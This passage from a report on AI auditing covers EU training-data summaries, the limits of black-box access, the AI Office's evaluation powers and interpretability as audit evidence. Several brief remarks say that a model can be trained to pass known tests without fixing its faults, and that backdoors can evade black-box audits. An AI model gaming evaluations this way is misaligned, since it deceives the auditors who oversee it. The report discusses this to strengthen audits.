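| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash, Poland) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft's document answered the question about public data by stating that the company follows the relevant laws on personal information.

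These scores mostly measure how well a provider filled in the form. Bria did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the form asks very little about such data. Its summary can therefore score well without naming any sources. The researchers worked from public documents, so a high score isn't evidence that the answers are true. The results on lineage were mixed. Bielik's summary names Mistral as the source of its base model, while SmolLM3's summary gives no details of the earlier model that SmolLM3 came from.

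By mid-2026 Maynard had found summaries for eleven models from seven providers, now including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and GPT-5.5, but still none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. Maynard thinks most of the missing companies are waiting for the 2027 deadline for older models, but that can't explain why he found no summary for Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. His list may be incomplete, because the EU keeps no register of summaries and the list omits Bria's.

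### Sources without reasons

Better compliance might not satisfy critics of these laws. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that people who know what a dataset contains still don't know why the developer chose that data or how they could object. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know what determines which page a crawler visits next. Research on crawlers suggests that this selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr also complains that documentation written afterwards makes improvised decisions look orderly and beyond question.

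In the loan example, suppose the bank's files included refusals that it later reversed after complaints of discrimination, and C's developer removed the reversals because a filter misclassified them as duplicates. A summary could name the bank and mention the removal of duplicates, but a reader would not know that the data no longer included the bank's corrections of its mistakes.

Orr's argument supports asking for more than names, but names are still useful. Without them, Thiel's team could not have connected LAION-5B to Stable Diffusion. Developers who are asked for their reasons can think of good ones later, so code, emails and test results from when the choices were made are better evidence. Annex XI already requires developers to give reasons for key design choices, but only officials see the answers.

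*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares data disclosures to nutrition labels, an analogy academics used when campaigning for such rules. A food inspector can check a label by testing the food, but there is no equally good test for a training summary, because it is hard to tell from a finished model which documents it was trained on.

Developers answer that their models are better than their rivals' because of how they choose and treat data. Goodwin calls this the "secret recipe" and reports that the industry fears competitors could work out training strategies from detailed disclosures. Elon Musk's xAI sued California, arguing that AB 2013 forces it to give up trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. According to Orr, a federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. But neither law makes developers publish exact mixtures or filtering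 rules, which they have the strongest case for keeping secret.

Developers also object to the burden. Goodwin mentions how hard it is to verify the licences of data that others collected. That is true, but a developer could write that it doesn't know. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by Blankvoort and colleagues, points out that small open-source teams managed to fill in the EU form, so large companies should be able to. Security is a more serious concern when outsiders want to inspect a model, because someone could steal or leak its weights.

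### What each kind of access can check

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies audits by what the auditor can access. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers materials beyond the model itself, including documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

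Combined with the methods described in earlier sections, each kind of access can test different claims:

| Access | How the model computes | Why it gave an output | What it was made from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Which inputs affect the output, but not the steps | Whether changing a stated reason changes the decision | Whether it shares unusual mistakes with another model |
| Grey-box (probabilities) | Small effects that don't change the final answer | How strongly a stated reason affects the result | Whether it descends from a model with a recorded training order |
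| White-box | Which components matter, and sometimes what they do | Whether the steps in an explanation match the model's | Whether its weights come from a known candidate, and in what proportions |
| Outside-the-box | What the developer designed and found in its own tests | Which version made the decision, and on what data | Teachers, filters and datasets that left no clear trace |

Black-box access is enough to investigate many complaints, including the one about the applicant's district. But Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. Auditors also can't try every input, so they can miss a backdoor or a rare failure.

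In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Whatever its merits for performance, the claim is clearly wrong for a model's ancestry, because an auditor could not learn from any set of questions to F that C's developer had licensed loan decisions from a bank.

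Access to the weights wouldn't reveal that either, since B and F contain none of C's weights. With complete records but no access to the model, the auditor could find D2 but couldn't tell whether F marks down the minority district. The auditor would need both the records and model access to test the regulator's suspicion that D2 taught F to discriminate.

To limit the security risk, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like through an interface that prevents copying the weights, or work in a secure room under a legal duty of confidentiality. This would give them nearly all the benefits of white-box access.

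Even full access to one company's model may not be enough. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that different companies usually control different parts of an AI system, and typically none can see the whole. In their example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another company's software classifies the situation as a crisis, and the system files a formal report. An audit of the language model alone would not explain how that happened. A lender's system could go wrong in the same way if a separate program added notes about the district before the application reached the model.

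### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers that include demanding documents, evaluating models, ordering corrections and fining a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to establish whether the provider has complied when documents are not enough.

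*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have. It can appoint independent experts, and must consider any contracts they had with the provider in the previous 12 months. It can also make the provider turn off logs that would record what the evaluators did, which makes it harder to train a model to pass their tests.

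These powers cover every kind of access in the table above, but according to the notice that accompanies the summary form, the Office will supervise the summaries without checking whether specific content was in the training data. If C's developer left D2 out of its records, routine supervision probably wouldn't reveal the omission.

On 24 August the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A whistleblower may be the best hope of filling a gap in a model's lineage, since the people who prepared a dataset are sometimes the only ones who know where it came from.

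Outsiders can already examine models without special access if the developers have published enough, as inneratom-ai did with neurons and the ES-Trace audit did with training data in 2026. For a closed model, auditors depend on the developer's consent or on powers like the Commission's.

### Interpretability as audit evidence

Auditors with access to a model's internals still need methods that turn millions of activations into evidence. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose that mechanistic interpretability should provide this evidence for regulators, certifiers, insurers and corporate customers. They want developers to design models for inspection from the start, with separate modules, fewer active components and "audit hooks" that would keep unalterable logs linking each output to the circuits behind it.

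An auditor could use such a model to check which circuits affected a refusal. A certifier could repeat the same intervention on each new version, such as switching off a circuit, and check that the output changes as before. An insurer could test how easily a safety-critical circuit fails.

For this to work, the logs would have to be unalterable and also identify the right circuits. The tests would have to cover the inputs the model receives in use and give the same result when different auditors run them. The developer would also have to accept design constraints that Sengupta and colleagues expect to reduce what a model of a given size can do.

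They also propose "provenance tracking", a record of how representations develop inside the model, and suggest that it would satisfy the documentation requirements of laws like the AI Act. This seems doubtful, because Annex XI requires information about where the training data came from, and even a perfect map of F's circuits wouldn't contain the name of the bank.

Sengupta and colleagues themselves list many reasons to doubt that current methods are reliable enough. Circuit analysis takes a lot of expert work and doesn't yet scale to the most advanced models. Several explanations may fit the same behaviour, and there are no widely adopted standards for judging them. They warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing story about a model's internals gives an auditor false confidence. One of their concerns, that many neurons respond to unrelated things, looks less serious after the 2026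 findings that most neurons have one main job. Even so, an auditor could know what each neuron does without knowing what they do together.

Certifying a model is much harder than finding a fault in it. If researchers find a circuit that responds to the applicant's district, and switching it off turns refusals into approvals, they have strong evidence of discrimination. To certify that the district doesn't affect the model's decisions, they would have to show that no circuit uses it in deciding any application.

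A small bias left in a model after a correction can still matter. Suppose a model scores 100,000 loan applicants and refuses anyone below 600. Before any penalty, the scores are spread evenly from 400 to 800, and a fifth of the applicants at every score live in a minority district, which is 50 people per point. If the model takes 20 points off their scores, it wrongly refuses about 1,000 of them. Researchers then find a circuit that accounts for 95% of the penalty, and the lender switches it off. The remaining one-point penalty still leads the model to wrongly refuse about 50 people. Accounting for 95% would be an excellent result by the standards of circuit research, but a certificate stating that the district had no effect on the scores would be false.

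Auditors can use interpretability now, as long as they don't rely on it to certify anything. For instance, if it helped them find a phrase common in one community that seemed to influence a model's decisions, they could change that phrase in real applications and count how many decisions change. The count would be good evidence of the phrase's effect even if their account of the model's internals turned out to be wrong.
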